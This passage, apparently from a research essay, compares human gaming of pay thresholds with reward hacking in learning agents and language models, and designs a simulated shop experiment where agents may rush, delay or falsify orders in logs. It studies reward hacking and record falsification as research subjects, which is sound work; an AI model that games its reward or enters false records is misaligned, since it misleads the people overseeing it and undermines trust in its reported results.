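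The models also rarely include an agent more capable than its principal. After an extensive search, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal's reasoning was more limited than the agent's. Most models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, that courts enforce contracts, and that the agent works for a wage.

Hanson replied that people can make the same complaint about simplified assumptions in any field, and that those who consider AI a special case should have to show why. More recent authors still want to use the analogy. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies it to language models that deceive their users, and *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) calls the lessons for language models from incomplete contracts "underexplored".

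Two of the objections matter less for thresholds and deadlines. The training software gives rewards automatically, so no court has to enforce them, and a reward can take the place of a wage in the mathematics. The assumption that the principal knows every possible action is a more serious problem. A designer can learn from pay records to watch for rushed orders and backdated contracts, but not for an exploit that no salesperson could have used.

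### Which predictions carry over

Evidence about people supports predictions about the direction of these effects in learning agents. An agent that can see its total and affect its next period should shift more output between periods when it is just short of a lump-sum reward than when it is far away. It should also shift more at a notch than at a kink, as the companies in Ma and Olson's study did in response to their tax rates. A linear reward should reduce this shifting, provided the agent bears the later loss.

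The records also suggest that researchers should examine the last steps of a period and the first steps of the next, results just past a threshold, and any records the agent can edit. Researchers should also check whether the agent neglects work that earns no reward, since the drug company's salespeople neglected doctors when the new plan paid for every extra sale.

We can't use evidence about people to predict how large these effects will be in learning agents. Larkin's estimate of what discounts cost the software vendor, for example, depends on that firm's prices, customers and commission rates. An elasticity measured among taxpayers depends on how much they dislike extra work, and an agent may not dislike it at all.

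Evidence about people also can't predict how fast an agent will learn to exploit a reward or how often it will do so. Deng and colleagues found that the same starting model could take very different amounts of training before hacking took over, depending on the settings. Exposure can help predict which exploit comes first in a given run, but someone has to measure it on the model and the scorer, because records of salespeople contain no information about either.

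Some predictions have no human counterpart. Agents may end episodes early or prolong them because of the sign of the reward. An exploit can also spread to every agent at once if they share parameters, as the four agents in *The AI Economist* did. The first exploit agents adopt may not last. Lyu and colleagues planted two exploits in four runs, one more frequent and the other more reliable. In three of those runs, agents adopted the frequent one first but had switched to the reliable one by step 300.

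### An experiment with people and agents

A single simulated task could test several of these predictions. Suppose an agent runs a small shop in periods of 30 steps. At each step it can look for a new customer, ask a customer to order early, delay an order, or enter a false order in the log. Moving an order earlier or later reduces the agent's reward by 0.2. The simulator detects one false order in ten and deducts 20 for each one it detects, an average of 2 per false order.

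The researchers would vary three things, giving eight versions:

- **Reward:** 0.5 for every order, or a lump sum of 10 for reaching a target.
- **Clock:** visible or hidden.
- **Customers:** new ones after every period, when the episode ends, or the same ones through an episode of twelve periods.

They would set the target so that an honest agent averaging 10 orders a period reaches it half the time. Both rewards then average 5. Each period would begin with a random number of orders already credited. This puts agents at different distances from the target by chance, which isn't possible with company records, and makes the order total a poor indicator of how much of the period has passed.

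If the agents respond to their payoffs, the versions with a visible clock should produce these patterns:

| Reward | New customers each period | Same customers throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Rushed orders near the end at every total; no false orders | Little shifting; no false orders |
| Lump sum at the target | Rushed and false orders, mainly when the target is within reach | The same rush, then a dip; delayed orders when the target is out of reach or already met |

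False orders should be rare under the linear reward because each one earns 0.5 but loses 2. An agent one order short of the target would gain 8 by entering a false order, though it would lose less by rushing a real one if a customer agreed. If the clock is hidden, the late rush should shrink or spread out, because moving an order within the same period gains nothing.

The simulator records which orders are real and when customers would have placed them, so the researchers could count extra effort, moved orders and false orders separately. They would measure spikes in the last steps and reversals in the next period. If the episode ends after one period, they could continue the simulation under a fixed policy and count the missing orders, a loss that would affect a real shop but not the agent.

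The same versions of the task should be given to agents that learn from scratch, to language models before and after training with each reward, and to paid people. The language models should also be given the task in unfamiliar wording that doesn't mention sales or quarters. If a model that hasn't been trained with either reward rushes only when the prompt mentions sales, it is probably imitating salespeople. If training with the lump sum creates a rush just short of the target in both wordings, and training with the linear reward doesn't, the threshold is the likely cause.

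For a task this small, the researchers could also calculate the best possible policy and measure how far each group falls short of it. People would need practice rounds first, because players of *The AI Economist* improved with experience. The researchers should record how often each agent tries each trick during training. Otherwise, an agent that never falsifies an order might look honest when it never tried falsifying one in training.
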